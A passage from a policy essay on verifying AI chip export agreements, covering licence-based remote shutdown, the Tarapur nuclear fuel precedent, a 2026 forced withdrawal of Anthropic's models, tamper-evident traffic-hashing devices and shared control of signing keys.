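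### Secrecy and remote shutdown

One worry for an honest recipient is that information will leak. Power readings contain no code or customer data, but a rival might learn from them that a company had begun a large training run. Attestation of data or saved models comes closer to revealing trade secrets. Better encryption can reduce this risk, and the exporter can agree to receive only a yes or no instead of the underlying figures.

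Recipients also worry that the exporter could shut down their chips. If the exporter stops renewing licences because one tenant is misusing 400 chips, it could also halt a hospital's work on the other 9,600. Since each licence names one chip, the exporter could in theory stop only the 400, but the tenant might then move its work to other chips. Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include kill switches. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, because many states will refuse to give another country that kind of leverage. Encryption doesn't remove this worry, because the recipient fears the exporter, which is authorised to use the switch.

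### Tarapur and the Anthropic withdrawal

In the 1970s the United States changed the terms on which it supplied nuclear fuel to India. It had agreed in 1963 to provide enriched uranium for the Tarapur reactors near Bombay for thirty years, and India had agreed to use no other fuel in them. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, Congress required full-scope safeguards even for exports under existing agreements. India argued that it had kept its side of the agreement. The Tarapur reactors were under international inspection, and the plutonium for the explosion had come from a different reactor, CIRUS. In 1980 the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow one more shipment, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead.

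The United States had a serious reason for the change, but India had made itself dependent on a promise that a later Congress could override. India asked for more protection when it negotiated its 2008 nuclear agreement with the United States. The United States agreed to support an Indian reserve of fuel for the lifetime of its reactors and, if supplies stopped, to join India in convening friendly suppliers to restore them. President Bush then told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding, which meant that India could not enforce its supplier's assurances.

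American companies have had a similar experience with AI. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A government that had built public services on those models could have done little except wait. Chips already in its own data centre would have kept working, an advantage that expiring licences would remove.

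The recipient's exposure to a cutoff depends on how long the licences last. Suppose each chip receives a 90-day licence every 30 days, so that at least 60 days always remain. A dispute that halted renewals for 19 days would not stop any chips. If the exporter instead issued 14-day licences every week, every chip would stop before the dispute ended. The longer licence also lets a cheating operator keep computing for at least 60 days after the exporter decides to act, but the exporter may accept this to get the recipient's agreement.

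Another protection, modelled on India's fuel reserve, would be for the exporter to deposit several months of signed licences with a third party, who would release them if renewals stopped without an agreed reason. The exporter could also promise a minimum notice period and list the breaches that would justify refusing renewal. These assurances would be as vulnerable to a change of law as the Tarapur contract, but licences already on deposit would keep working even if the US government changed its policy.

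### Designs that both sides could trust

Publishing the complete design of a guarantee processor would let the recipient's engineers search for backdoors. They would also have to confirm that the installed chip matched the published design, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists as an unsolved research problem. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite a survey that found no single method sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Such an adversary could hide a change during design or manufacture that a software update couldn't fix.

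Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. They would place devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world to compute hashes of the traffic. A passive optical splitter would give the host a copy of everything sent to the exporter, so the host could confirm that only hashes were leaving. Where the system needs random numbers, the two sides would generate them together so that neither could choose the result. The exporter could later ask for the data behind any hash and have it examined in a secure facility, without seeing it.

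The system is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the cables, not to stop the work itself. Someone would also have to guard the building, because an engineer could carry the results out on hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues assume the building is monitored but do not work out how. Joint inspection could help. The host could examine the devices before installation, and both governments could seal them and return to check the seals. Ansari argues that it is more realistic to require equipment that reveals tampering than equipment that nobody can tamper with.

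Shared control of keys addresses the fear of shutdown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose the exporter, the host and a neutral body each hold one key to the licences. If renewal needs all three keys, any one party can shut down the data centre by refusing to sign. If renewal needs any two keys, the exporter can't stop the chips alone and the host can't keep them running alone, so the neutral body settles disputes. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is the real authority, whatever the agreement calls them.

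Finding that neutral body would be hard, since AI chips have no equivalent of the IAEA. Ansari knows of no prototype for shared control of training runs and notes that nobody has settled what should happen when a keyholder fails to respond. The arrangement must also cover firmware updates, because if the exporter's chip maker can change the software without the other keyholders' approval, it can change the rule requiring their signatures.
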